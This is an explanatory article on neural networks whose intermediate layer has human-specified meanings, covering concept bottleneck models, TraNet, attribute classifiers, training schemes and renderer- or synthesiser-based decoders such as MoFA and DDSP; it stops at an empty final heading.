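# Interpretable encoder-decoder networks with a human-specified intermediate representation

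## What is a human-specified intermediate representation?

An encoder-decoder network is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an input, such as an X-ray or a line of text, into a list of numbers called the intermediate representation, and the decoder turns that list into an output, such as a diagnosis or a translation. In most networks, nobody chooses what these numbers stand for, and people usually have trouble interpreting them after training. When the representation is human-specified, people decide what the numbers mean before training. For example, they might reserve one number for the presence of a bone spur and another for the narrowing of a joint, then train the encoder to match what radiologists recorded for the same X-rays.

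In the usual notation x is the input, y the correct output, g the encoder and f the decoder. A hat marks a prediction. The whole network then computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to define a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts human-specified concepts and then predicts its output from those concepts alone. Each concept is a named variable in the intermediate representation. A human annotator supplies the concepts' true values, c, for the training examples, and the encoder estimates them as ĉ = g(x). In the paper's medical example, x is a knee X-ray, c is a list of ten findings such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and y is a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis. Task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches y, and concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches c.

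"Bottleneck" means that f's only input is g(x). Two patients whose X-rays yield the same ten numbers receive the same grade, even if the X-rays look very different. The design provides no intended way for a sign of disease outside the ten findings to affect the grade. This restriction also makes the design attractive to doctors, because they can look for the reason behind a grade in ten named numbers.

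A concept need not cause the output. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may correlate with arthritis strongly enough to help predict its grade, although producing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis.

### How a unit gets its meaning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct one. In an end-to-end model, the loss depends only on the output, so training does not favor a middle layer that a person could read. Information such as whether a number has a 2 in the tens place may end up spread over thirty units, each of which also encodes part of something else. Training again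 from different random weights will probably spread it differently.

Assigning a meaning therefore requires training the network to represent it. Koh and colleagues take an existing network, resize one of its layers to exactly k units, one for each of k concepts, and add a second loss that grows as each unit departs from its concept. The training data then has to come in triples (x, c, y) instead of pairs, and someone has to provide the concept labels c. These labels are needed only during training, since the trained encoder predicts the concepts for each new input.

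### TraNet: forty units for four digits

TraNet is one of the smallest networks that show all of this. *Encouraging an Appropriate Representation Simplifies Training of Neural Networks* (Buza, 2019) trains it to translate the written numbers 0 to 9999 from English to German. TraNet represents text as 50 letter slots with 29 units each, one per possible symbol, so the input and output each have 1,450 units. In each slot, the unit for the letter present is 1 and the rest are 0 (one-hot coding). The network has three hidden layers of 1,000, 40 and 1,000 units. The encoder ends at the 40-unit layer, and the decoder begins there.

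The figure of 40 comes from the decimal system. A number below 10,000 has four digits once one pads it with zeros, and Buza gives each digit ten units, again with a single 1 among zeros. "Two hundred and twenty-five" becomes 0225, and the correct state of the middle layer is this:

| Place | Digit | The ten units for this place | Active unit (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
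| Hundreds | 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 13 |
| Tens | 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 23 |
| Ones | 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 36 |

The encoder has to produce 40 numbers, which are the four rows laid end to end. This takes some work because the input consists only of letters in slots, and the same word can appear in different slots. For example, unit 36 has to come on for "five" whether the word fills slots 24 to 27, as in "two hundred and twenty-five", slots 8 to 11, as in "twenty-five", or slots 1 to 4, when it stands alone.

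The decoder receives only the 40 numbers, not the English letters. Unit 13 corresponds to "zweihundert". Units 23 and 36 together correspond to "funfundzwanzig", literally "five-and-twenty", because German puts the ones before the tens. Buza leaves out the umlauts, so the word has a plain u. The two 2s of 0225 occupy different units, so the decoder can turn one into "zwei" and the other into "zwanzig". In Buza's spelling, the correct full output is "zweihundert funfundzwanzig".

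Buza set aside 100 random numbers for testing, trained on the other 9,900, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. He trained the same network in two ways. In conventional training, the loss depended only on the German letters, so the 40 middle units could represent anything that helped. In what he calls encouraged training, he trained the encoder to turn English into the digit code and, separately, the decoder to turn the digit code into German. The conventional network translated no test number exactly, while the encouraged network got 95.8% right on average. For 4,225, the encouraged network correctly wrote "viertausendzweihundert funfundzwanzig", while the conventional network wrote "vieatausenazieihundert aieaanaaaanai". Many of the encouraged network's errors were a single wrong letter, such as "einundneenzig" for "einundneunzig".

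The second task used the same digit code, but the input was an image of four handwritten digits side by side, 64 by 16 pixels, and the output was the number in English words. Buza assembled 100,000 training images from 1,493 pictures of single digits and 1,000 test images from 100 other pictures, again repeating the process five times. Conventional training produced no correct transcriptions, only strings like "fivet huusadd ne hundded and". With the digit code, the network transcribed 74.9% of the test images perfectly. Because all four digits must be read correctly, an encoder that read single digits with 93% accuracy would produce about this result if misread digits were the only source of error and occurred independently. Buza doesn't report the accuracy of the digit layer, so it is unclear how many of the failures began in the encoder and how many in the decoder.

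Both encoders are trained to output the same 40 numbers, so in principle one could attach the handwriting encoder to the German decoder and go from image to German without training on that pair. Buza does not report trying this. It probably wouldn't work with two conventionally trained networks, because nothing makes their middle layers use the same representation.

The jump from zero to 95.8% shows that a well-chosen representation can make a small network succeed at a task with an obvious halfway point. It is not evidence that end-to-end training fails in general. The conventional network has the same layers as the encouraged one, so it had the capacity for the task, but its training failed to find a solution. Buza adds that conventional networks with more layers performed about as well as encouraged TraNet, and that methods from the theory of formal languages solve the translation task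 perfectly. The encouraged network also received 40 additional correct numbers for every training example. These could be computed automatically, because the digits of a number follow from the number, whereas for an X-ray a radiologist would have to examine the image.

The journal version, Buza (2020), *Encouraging an appropriate representation simplifies training of neural networks*, adds that encouraged training ran about 5% faster. Buza also argues that on other tasks, conventional training may need many more passes through the data to reach the same accuracy, which would widen the gap in total training time, but he does not measure this.

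Buza also argues that a domain expert can "debug" an encouraged network. If the output is wrong, the expert checks whether the 40 middle units are close to the digit code they should hold. Suppose the network translated "two hundred and twenty-five" as 235. If unit 24, the 3 of the tens place, is on instead of unit 23, the encoder has encoded the English incorrectly. If unit 23 is on, as it should be, the encoder was correct and the decoder produced the wrong word. A conventional middle layer has no correct state to compare against. The argument is sound, but Buza did not test it with people. He also suggests, again without an experiment, running encouraged and conventional models side by side in areas such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis, and giving special attention to the cases where they disagree.

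### What it is easy to confuse with this

People put human knowledge into the middle of recognition systems long before deep learning, by writing features by hand. As Koh and colleagues describe it, an engineer doing this writes a function that calculates each feature from the raw input, and such features tend to be low-level, like the direction of an edge. With a human-specified representation, people only name each variable and label examples of it, and the encoder learns to compute it from the pixels. The variables can therefore include "bone spur", which radiologists can recognise but nobody would want to define in terms of grey values.

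A second related design trains a network to predict the concepts as a side task. One branch maps x to c, another maps x to y, and an auxiliary loss penalizes errors in c. This may well improve the network, but the decoder doesn't have to use the concepts, and changing a predicted concept by hand doesn't change ŷ. Some designs pass the decoder both the predicted concepts and x. Changing a concept then has some effect, but the decoder can still use the original input through what Koh and colleagues call a side channel. Buza's general notion of encouraging a representation is broad enough to include such cases. He imagines a traffic-sign network with thousands of hidden units, a few of which respond to triangles, octagons or the letters of "STOP", while the rest are unconstrained. TraNet is stricter, because all 40 units of its middle layer have a prescribed role.

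One can also leave the training unchanged and search the trained network for concepts, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its inner layers. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) splits interpretable networks into a backbone, a map from the backbone's numbers to concepts, and a map from concepts to the output. The first two correspond to the encoder and the last to the decoder. He notes that the concept map performs the same operation in a probe as in a concept bottleneck. The bottleneck's training loss defines what its concepts mean from the start, while the probe recovers a meaning afterwards using extra data and labels. This search can fail if the network never formed the concept.

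### The attribute recognisers of 2009

The idea predates its current name. In 2009, three image recognition papers put describable properties, or "attributes", between the image and the prediction. They used separately trained classifiers instead of one deep network, but they also went from input to named properties to output.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted a system to recognise animals without training images of them. They collected more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and used a table of 85 attributes that people associate with those animals. A system can learn attributes such as shape and colour from pictures of other animals. A person then describes the new animal by its attributes, and the system uses that description instead of training pictures. This works only if people know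 in advance what the units in the middle layer mean, because nobody could describe an animal using unnamed units.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers to score faces on attributes such as gender, age and hair colour. To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a final classifier compared their two lists of 65 scores, without access to the pixels. This reduced the error rate on a standard collection of faces by 23.92% relative to the previous best method, although many of the attribute classifiers were unreliable (the one for wavy hair was right 64.49% of the time, compared with 95.33% for smiling). Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers that scored how much a part of a face resembled the same part in certain reference people, to capture features "that cannot be described" in words, or not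 concisely. Using both sets of classifiers brought the total reduction in error to 31.68%.

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues wanted a system that could describe an object it had no name for as "furry with four legs", and they wrote that this requires "an intermediate representation with known semantics". They listed 64 attributes for 20 classes of object. When they gave a simple statistical classifier the true attributes, as recorded by human annotators, it told the classes apart with only 74% accuracy. A cat and a dog, for example, can share every attribute on the list. A better decoder might have raised the accuracy, but a better encoder could not have, because the attribute values were already correct. To compensate, they added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each a learned distinction between randomly chosen groups, which made the representation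 somewhat less readable.

Farhadi and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on whether an attribute was true about 84% of the time, for both experts and paid online workers. A classifier named for one attribute may also have learned to detect another. In the training pictures, nearly every wheel was on a metal vehicle, so a "wheel" classifier could do well by detecting metal, and would then fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between wheels and metal was 0.71 in the training collection and 0.17 in a second collection that the group gathered for testing, but the predictions of the wheel and metal classifiers still correlated at 0.56 on the second collection. The group reduced this to 0.28 by choosing, for each attribute, the image features that separated examples within one class, such as cars with visible wheels from cars without.

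Koh and colleagues write that end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these early recognisers, which left the impression that using named concepts makes predictions worse. For years afterwards, bottlenecks were more popular for problems with few training examples, where concepts learned on one class can carry over to another.

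## How is a network trained to use one?

In the recognisers of 2009, the attribute classifiers were trained first and the final classifier afterwards. In a deep network, the encoder and decoder can also be trained together, so that errors in the output can change what the encoder produces. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair on a set of knee X-rays and a set of bird photographs.

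### Knees and birds

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which gathers data on people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where a data point is one knee at one visit. The output is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 4. Radiologists had recorded most findings only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues assumed that everyone else had no such findings and entered zeros for them. As a result, the findings cannot separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so Koh and colleagues merged these two grades, leaving a four-level scale from 0 to 3.

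The Initiative lists 18 findings per knee. Eight of them, including four kinds of cyst, were each absent from at least 95% of the training data. The encoder had too few examples to learn these eight, and including them made the predicted grades worse, so Koh and colleagues dropped them. The remaining ten are bone spurs and hardened bone (sclerosis), each at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The choice of concepts therefore depended partly on the training data, and the model cannot report cysts even though a radiologist may well care about them.

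The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not birders had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, with only one worker making each mark. One worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wings", every crow photograph received that mark. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species after the vote.

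The vote also makes each label describe a species instead of a single photograph. "Black wings" applies to every crow, including one whose wings are out of the frame. Where males and females of a species look different, the label is wrong for some of the photographs. An encoder could match the labels in such cases only by identifying the species first and inferring the attribute from it. The knee labels, by contrast, describe individual X-rays, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

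### Three training schemes

All three schemes use two losses, the task loss L_Y for the output and the concept loss L_C for the concepts, added up over all k of them. For the knees, Koh and colleagues treat grades and findings as points on a scale and use squared error for both. For the birds they use cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Training minimises the following losses, summed over all training examples:

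| Scheme | Loss for the encoder g | Loss for the decoder f | Decoder's input in training | Decoder's input in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) | True concepts c | Predicted concepts ĉ |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed | ĉ from the finished encoder | Predicted concepts ĉ |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, minimised together with g | ĉ from an encoder that is still changing | Predicted concepts ĉ |

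Buza trained the encoder and decoder of the encouraged version of TraNet independently, so the decoder learned German from correct digit codes and never from the encoder's output. Independent training is simple, and two teams could do it in parallel, but the decoder then has to work with inputs unlike those it learned from. Koh and colleagues, for example, cut off the fractions that their data gives for some findings, so the true values are whole grades. The encoder produces values in between, and some of them are wrong.

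Suppose the encoder is bad at detecting sclerosis on the outer side of the thigh bone. An independently trained decoder learned from the radiologists' values, so it gives this finding full weight, and the encoder's mistakes affect the grade. A sequentially trained decoder learned from the encoder's predictions. If the predicted sclerosis was only weakly related to the correct grade in training, the decoder will rely more on other findings, such as joint space narrowing. Even this decoder probably receives slightly less accurate values in use than in training, because encoders tend to be more accurate on their training images.

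In joint training the encoder adapts too. It may learn to predict slightly more sclerosis when other features of the image suggest a severe grade, provided this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the concept loss. The output improves, but the unit labelled "sclerosis" now responds partly to those other features. On the bird data, joint training gave the lowest task error of the three schemes. On the knee data, it tied with sequential training. Independent training did slightly worse there, although its decoder did best once all ten predictions were replaced with true values.

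The number λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. As λ approaches zero, concept errors stop counting, and the result is an ordinary end-to-end model with a layer of k units. As λ grows without limit, no improvement in the output can make up for even a small loss of concept accuracy, so the encoder becomes the one that training on the concept loss alone would produce. The decoder's weights do not affect the concept loss, so they still adapt to the task using the encoder's predictions, which makes this limit the same as sequential training.

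Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which gave 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. These two values aren't directly comparable, because the bird loss adds up 112 concept terms instead of ten and the two tasks measure error in different units. On the knees, 0.01 was too low. The ten units no longer matched the findings well, and replacing their values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

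All of these schemes need an adjustment for rare concepts. A bird attribute is present in about one in ten cases, so an encoder could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting "absent". Koh and colleagues gave more weight to errors on the rarer answer, in proportion to its rarity.

### Hard and soft codes

Each bird attribute is either present or absent. For each one, the encoder calculates a score, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8, for example, becomes a probability of 0.69, which rounds to 1. The decoder can receive the score, the probability, or the rounded value. The score and the probability are soft codes, and the rounded value is a hard code.

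A hard code is easier to read and can carry less extra information, since ten yes-or-no values have only 1,024 possible combinations. If the values are probabilities, a decoder may learn to use the difference between 0.69 and 0.74 for something unrelated to the attribute's name, which is one way leakage occurs.

Hard codes cause a problem in joint training, which adjusts each weight using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Suppose a small change to one of the encoder's weights raises the score from 0.8 to 0.81, and so raises the probability from 0.690 to 0.692. If the decoder receives the probability directly, its output and the task loss change slightly. If the probability is rounded first, the decoder receives a 1 both times and the task loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and does not show which way to move the encoder's weight. The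 rounded value changes only at the threshold, where it jumps and so has no gradient.

Independent and sequential training avoid this, because neither sends the task loss back through the code. The encoder learns from the concept loss, which can be calculated from the probability before it is rounded. Joint training commonly uses the straight-through estimator, in which the network rounds when it computes the output but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. The resulting gradient is approximate but often good enough for training.

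Another way is to start with a soft code and harden it gradually. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele do this with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Before applying it, they divide the scores by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.1, the first probability is above 0.9999. They lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training, and when using the trained network they set the largest value to 1 and the others to 0. They applied this to a layer whose units had no prescribed meanings, but it should work equally well for units such as the ten that represent a TraNet digit.

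Koh and colleagues used soft codes for the sequential and joint bird models, passing raw scores to the decoders. When they passed probabilities in the joint model instead, its share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squeezing the scores into probabilities makes training harder. This is plausible because the sigmoid is almost flat for large positive or negative scores, so gradients that pass through it there become very small.

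### Inserting a layer into a finished network

One can also add a specified representation to a network that already works. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) did this in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* and called the results Semantic Bottleneck Networks. They note that training from scratch with an extra concept loss requires carefully balancing the losses. They started instead from PSPNet, an existing image segmentation network, which assigned every pixel of a street photograph from the Cityscapes collection to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or bicycle.

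Losch and colleagues took their concepts from Broden+, a group of datasets in which annotators had outlined materials and parts of objects. They picked 70 of its 377 concepts by hand as relevant to streets. Eleven are materials (brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile and wood). The other 59 are parts of 12 kinds of object, including 14 parts of a person and nine of a car. They left out whole objects because a "car" concept would have moved the segmentation to an earlier layer without explaining it.

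An image has many locations, so each concept needs a channel, which is a map with one number per location, rather than the single number used in the knee model. Losch and colleagues used sequential training, with the first part of an existing network, PSPNet, as most of the encoder. They cut PSPNet at an inner layer, kept the first part fixed, and trained linear classifiers on the Broden+ images to predict 70 concepts from that layer's channels. They then inserted these classifiers at the cut, resized the next layer to accept 70 channels, and retrained the second part of PSPNet on Cityscapes while keeping everything before it fixed.

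They tried several positions for the cut. The table gives two measures of accuracy on the Cityscapes validation images. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels assigned to the right class. Overlap for a class is the area where prediction and truth coincide, divided by the area that either covers. Mean overlap averages this over the classes, so small classes count as much as roads.

| Network | Channels at the cut, before and after | Mean overlap | Pixel accuracy |
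|---|---|---|---|
| Original PSPNet | No bottleneck | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| PSPNet with the same extra training | No bottleneck | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Bottleneck after the fourth block | 1,024 to 70 | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Bottleneck after the pyramid layer | 4,096 to 70 | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| Bottleneck at the second-to-last layer | 512 to 70 | 65.1% | 94.3% |

The bottleneck after the fourth block had almost no effect of its own on mean overlap. The network with this bottleneck scored 2.3 points lower than the original PSPNet, but PSPNet without a bottleneck lost just as much when Losch and colleagues trained it for the same 10,000 additional steps. They attribute the drop to the loss function, which rewards correct pixels rather than overlap. Bottlenecks placed later in the network lowered overlap more, perhaps because fewer layers remained after them to combine the concepts of neighbouring locations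 into objects.

Using fewer concepts also lowered the mean overlap. After the pyramid layer, it was 76.4% with all 377 concepts, 65.1% with 36, and 26.0% with six. Losch and colleagues also tried concepts with no relevance to streets. With fewer than about 60 concepts, the relevant ones did better, but with 86 the difference was negligible. They conjecture that a set this large contains more concepts than the task needs. The negligible difference is also a reason for caution about soft codes, since a decoder can evidently segment a street quite well from channels that are supposed to stand for unrelated things.

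To check that the later layers use the concepts sensibly, Losch and colleagues set all positive evidence for parts of buildings to zero. With the bottleneck after the fourth block, the overlap for buildings fell from 91.4% to 0, while the overlap for cars hardly changed. Removing the evidence for bicycle parts lowered the overlap for bicycles from 74.1% to 7.7%, but also lowered it for motorbikes from 63.2% to 11.6%, presumably because both have wheels and handlebars. With the bottleneck after the pyramid layer, the effect was weaker, and buildings kept an overlap of 25.5% without any building evidence.

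### Where the concept labels come from

Expert labels are the most expensive and still contain errors. In the knee data, two radiologists read each grade and each joint space and had a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but only one radiologist judged the bone spurs and the sclerosis. Koh and colleagues note that a doctor who has to look at an X-ray anyway may need little extra time to record the findings. Good concepts can also reduce the number of X-rays needed. In the knee study, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an end-to-end model trained on all of it. Crowdworkers cost less than radiologists, but their bird labels had to be combined by vote to be usable.

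A network can learn the concepts from other images that already have labels for them, as Losch and colleagues did with Broden+. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach to predicting how scenic a landscape is. Its photographs come from ScenicOrNot, a collection of about 212,000 images from across Great Britain that members of the public scored from 1 to 10. ScenicOrNot has no labels for what the images contain, so the concepts come from SUN Attributes, a separate collection with 102 attributes such as "climbing", "swimming" and "natural".

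Marcos and colleagues first trained the encoder on the SUN images alone. Their decoder combines attributes into groups by multiplying the attributes' probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. A group of two equally weighted attributes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.3, whereas their average would be 0.5. A group is thus active only if all its attributes are likely, and the model can score "swimming" higher in a wild place than elsewhere. Finally, they trained the encoder and decoder jointly, with ten images from each collection at a time. The ScenicOrNot images supplied the task loss and the SUN images the concept loss, so no image needed both kinds of label. They multiplied the task loss by 0.1, which corresponds to a λ of 10 in the notation above.

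The finished model ranked the ScenicOrNot test images slightly less well than an end-to-end network, with a rank correlation with the public's scores of 0.609, compared with 0.645. Before the joint step, its correlation was 0.468. On the SUN images, its attribute predictions remained almost as accurate as those of a network trained only to predict attributes. Marcos and colleagues also ran both models on 1.7 million Flickr photographs and compared each model's average score for each map square with the public's scores for the same square. The two models did about equally well on this test, and the researchers suggest that the end-to-end network's lead may partly come from overfitting to ScenicOrNot.

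They could not measure whether the attributes were correct on the landscapes, so they mapped the groups and compared them with a land-cover map. Groups with mountain attributes were most active over bare rock, and groups with water activities along the coast. This is encouraging evidence that the attributes are right on average, but it doesn't show that they are right for any particular photograph. The concept loss also covered only the SUN images, so joint training could have changed what an attribute responds to on the landscapes without anyone noticing.

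Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can label the target images directly at almost no cost. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two main methods. In the first, a model such as CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists serves as the concept's score. The second is to ask a model whether the concept is present. Some models also draw a box around the concept, which helps to filter out doubtful detections. Often a language model proposes the list of concepts too, so people supply only the class names.

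Debole and colleagues tested three designs of this kind on three datasets. The generated labels could differ considerably from human annotations, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. They also found no strong correlation between concept quality and output accuracy. For example, a model might wrongly detect a necktie in a portrait and use it to correctly classify the person as a man.

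In a follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured concept accuracy with the F1 score, which counts both false detections and missed cases. They averaged the score over "present" and "absent" for each concept, then over all concepts. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the best of three designs that rely on generated labels. The last column shows the CLIP version of a hybrid that Debole and colleagues propose.

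| Dataset | All expert labels | Generated labels (best of three) | 340 labelled images | 340 labelled images, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

On Shapes3D, about 14% of the concept values are positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would score roughly 0.46. The generated labels did only somewhat better than that on these simple shapes and no better on the skin lesions. On the birds, they did well with only one of the three designs, and the other two scored 0.56 and 0.48. On the faces, the design with a concept score of 0.58 predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.99, while the model trained on all the expert labels scored 0.96. Someone judging by the output alone would therefore pick the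 model with the worse concepts.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. A model with generated labels still recognised more than 85% of the images in a set of 100 everyday classes. This is possible because, in several popular designs, the encoder multiplies the numbers from a fixed image network by one matrix, and the decoder multiplies the result by another. A single matrix could replace the two, so with enough concepts the model can match any direct linear classifier, whatever the concepts are.

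Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step inside the encoder, after which replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to around 60%. The concepts now made a difference, but guessing would give only 1%, so the added step reduces the problem without removing it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests such models on synthetic data about robots, reports that correcting concept values by hand can make a model less accurate when its concept set was generated automatically.

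The hybrid in the last column of the table is designed to need few expert labels. It uses a vision-language model only to judge which images are similar, and estimates the concepts of a new image from labelled images close to it. The 340 labelled images made up between 0.7% and 7% of the training data, depending on the dataset. The hybrid beat the generated labels on all four datasets. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary model with every label on the skin lesions, but clearly lower on the faces. These results come from the people who designed the hybrid. Still, a few hundred expert labels look worth paying for, and some are needed anyway to measure how accurate the generated labels are.

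## Can the meaning be fixed without labelled examples?

Expert concept labels are expensive, and generated ones are often wrong. People need neither if they already know how to compute the output from the intermediate representation, because they can write the decoder as a program or an equation and train only the encoder.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of black discs. The decoder is a drawing program that takes three numbers and draws a disc, using the first two as the position of its centre and the third as its radius. The network is an autoencoder, so the correct output y is the input picture x. The loss measures the difference between the drawing and the picture. The encoder can make this loss small only by outputting the position and the radius, in that order, because the program would draw any other three numbers as a different disc. Training therefore doesn't require anyone to measure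 the discs in the pictures.

The program has to be differentiable so that gradients can pass back through it to the encoder. A program that rounded the radius to whole pixels, for example, would cause the same problem as a hard code in joint training.

### Redrawing a face

In *MoFA* (2017), Tewari, Zollhöfer and colleagues apply this idea to photographs of faces. Their decoder is a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of a scene. The encoder turns one photograph into 257 numbers:

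| Part of the code | Numbers | What the renderer does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80 | Changes the geometry of an average face |
| Expression | 64 | Deforms this geometry further, for example into a smile |
| Skin reflectance | 80 | Changes how much red, green and blue light each point of the skin reflects |
| Camera | 6 | Sets the viewing angle (3) and position (3) |
| Lighting | 27 | Sets how much light arrives from each direction (9 for each of three colours) |

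The renderer starts with a mesh of about 24,000 points, whose average positions come from 3D scans of 100 men and 100 women. It computes the positions V for a particular face as

V = A + E₁α + E₂δ

where A is the average face, α holds the 80 shape numbers and δ the 64 expression numbers. Each column of E₁ is one typical way in which the scanned faces differ, and each column of E₂ is one typical way in which expressions deform a face. A similar formula gives the reflectance of each point. The renderer then places the points in the image as a pinhole camera would, and multiplies each point's reflectance by the light that reaches it. The loss compares the resulting colour with the colour of the photograph at the same place, averaged over all points that face the camera. A further term penalises shapes, expressions and reflectances that are far from average.

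Tewari and colleagues trained the encoder on 142,000 photographs without labels for any of the 257 numbers. They initially set the weights of its last layer to zero, so its first guess for every photograph was the average face in the middle of the picture. They still relied on human knowledge through the scans, a landmark detector that they used to discard unsuitable photographs, and the encoder's earlier training on other images.

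Training a version of MoFA on 100,000 rendered images reduced the average error in the points' positions from 21.6 to 4.5 mm, measured on rendered faces with known geometry. On 180 images of nine real people, the error was 1.9 mm, or 1.7 mm when the training loss also included the positions of 46 facial landmarks. An older method, which searches for the best parameters for each picture separately, reached 1.4 mm but took about a minute per picture, while MoFA's encoder took four milliseconds.

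The 257 numbers are less readable than the ten findings of the knee model. A person can tell which of them describe the light and which describe the face, but the 80 shape numbers come from a statistical analysis of the scans, and nobody chose any of them to represent a particular feature, such as a long nose. The numbers are also poor for identifying people. When Tewari and colleagues used MoFA to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 92% for a network trained on several photographs of each person.

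### Adding up sine waves

A note from a violin consists mostly of a fundamental frequency, which people hear as its pitch, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. In *DDSP* (2020), Engel, Hantrakul and colleagues build this into a synthesiser that neural networks can train through. The harmonic part of the sound at sample n is

x(n) = A₁(n) sin φ₁(n) + A₂(n) sin φ₂(n) + … + A_K(n) sin φ_K(n)

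with K around 100. The phase φ_k says where the k-th sine wave is in its cycle. It grows at each sample by 2π times the frequency f_k, expressed in cycles per sample, and f_k is always k times the fundamental f₀. The strength of each harmonic is A_k = A · c_k, where A sets the overall level and the shares c_k add up to 1.

Suppose the pitch is 220 Hz, the A below middle C, the overall level is 0.6, and only three harmonics are present, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

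| Harmonic k | Frequency | Strength A_k | Growth of φ_k per sample, at 16,000 samples a second | Frequency one octave lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 Hz | 0.30 | 0.086 radians | 110 Hz |
| 2 | 440 Hz | 0.18 | 0.173 radians | 220 Hz |
| 3 | 660 Hz | 0.12 | 0.259 radians | 330 Hz |

Changing the single number f₀ from 220 to 110 moves every harmonic, as the last column shows. The synthesiser also produces breath and bow noise by passing random noise through a filter that can change over time.

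DDSP's decoder is only partly fixed. The code holds a pitch and a loudness for each moment, and an ordinary trained network converts them into the strengths of the harmonics and the settings of the noise filter. The pitch also goes straight to the synthesiser, and this direct connection fixes its meaning. A standard formula computes the loudness from the recording, so it needs no learning. For a collection of 70,379 notes from many instruments, Engel and colleagues added 16 unnamed numbers per moment to describe the timbre, although they note that nothing strictly limits these numbers to timbre. The version for solo violin omitted them and learned from 13 minutes of music.

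Engel and colleagues compared the pitch of the synthesised sound with that of the original on the collection of notes. The average error was 0.02 semitones when CREPE, an existing pitch tracker, supplied the pitch, and 0.80 semitones when an encoder had to learn the pitch along with everything else. A network without a built-in synthesiser had an error of 1.00 semitones, even though it received CREPE's pitch as an input. However, CREPE partly helped the encoder that learned the pitch, because part of that encoder's loss compared how CREPE's inner layers responded to the original and to the synthesised sound. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the equation alone can teach an encoder pitch.

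The equation worked outside the range of the training data. When Engel and colleagues lowered a violin recording by an octave, below any pitch in the training set, the result was coherent and resembled a cello. They had to give the lower pitch only to the synthesiser, because the trained part of the decoder produced unrealistic harmonics for pitches far outside its training range.

Some later systems use such a synthesiser but let information bypass it. *NaturalL2S* (2025), which generates speech from silent video of a speaker's lips, uses a DDSP synthesiser's sound as an extra input to a neural network that produces the final audio.

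### When different codes give the same output

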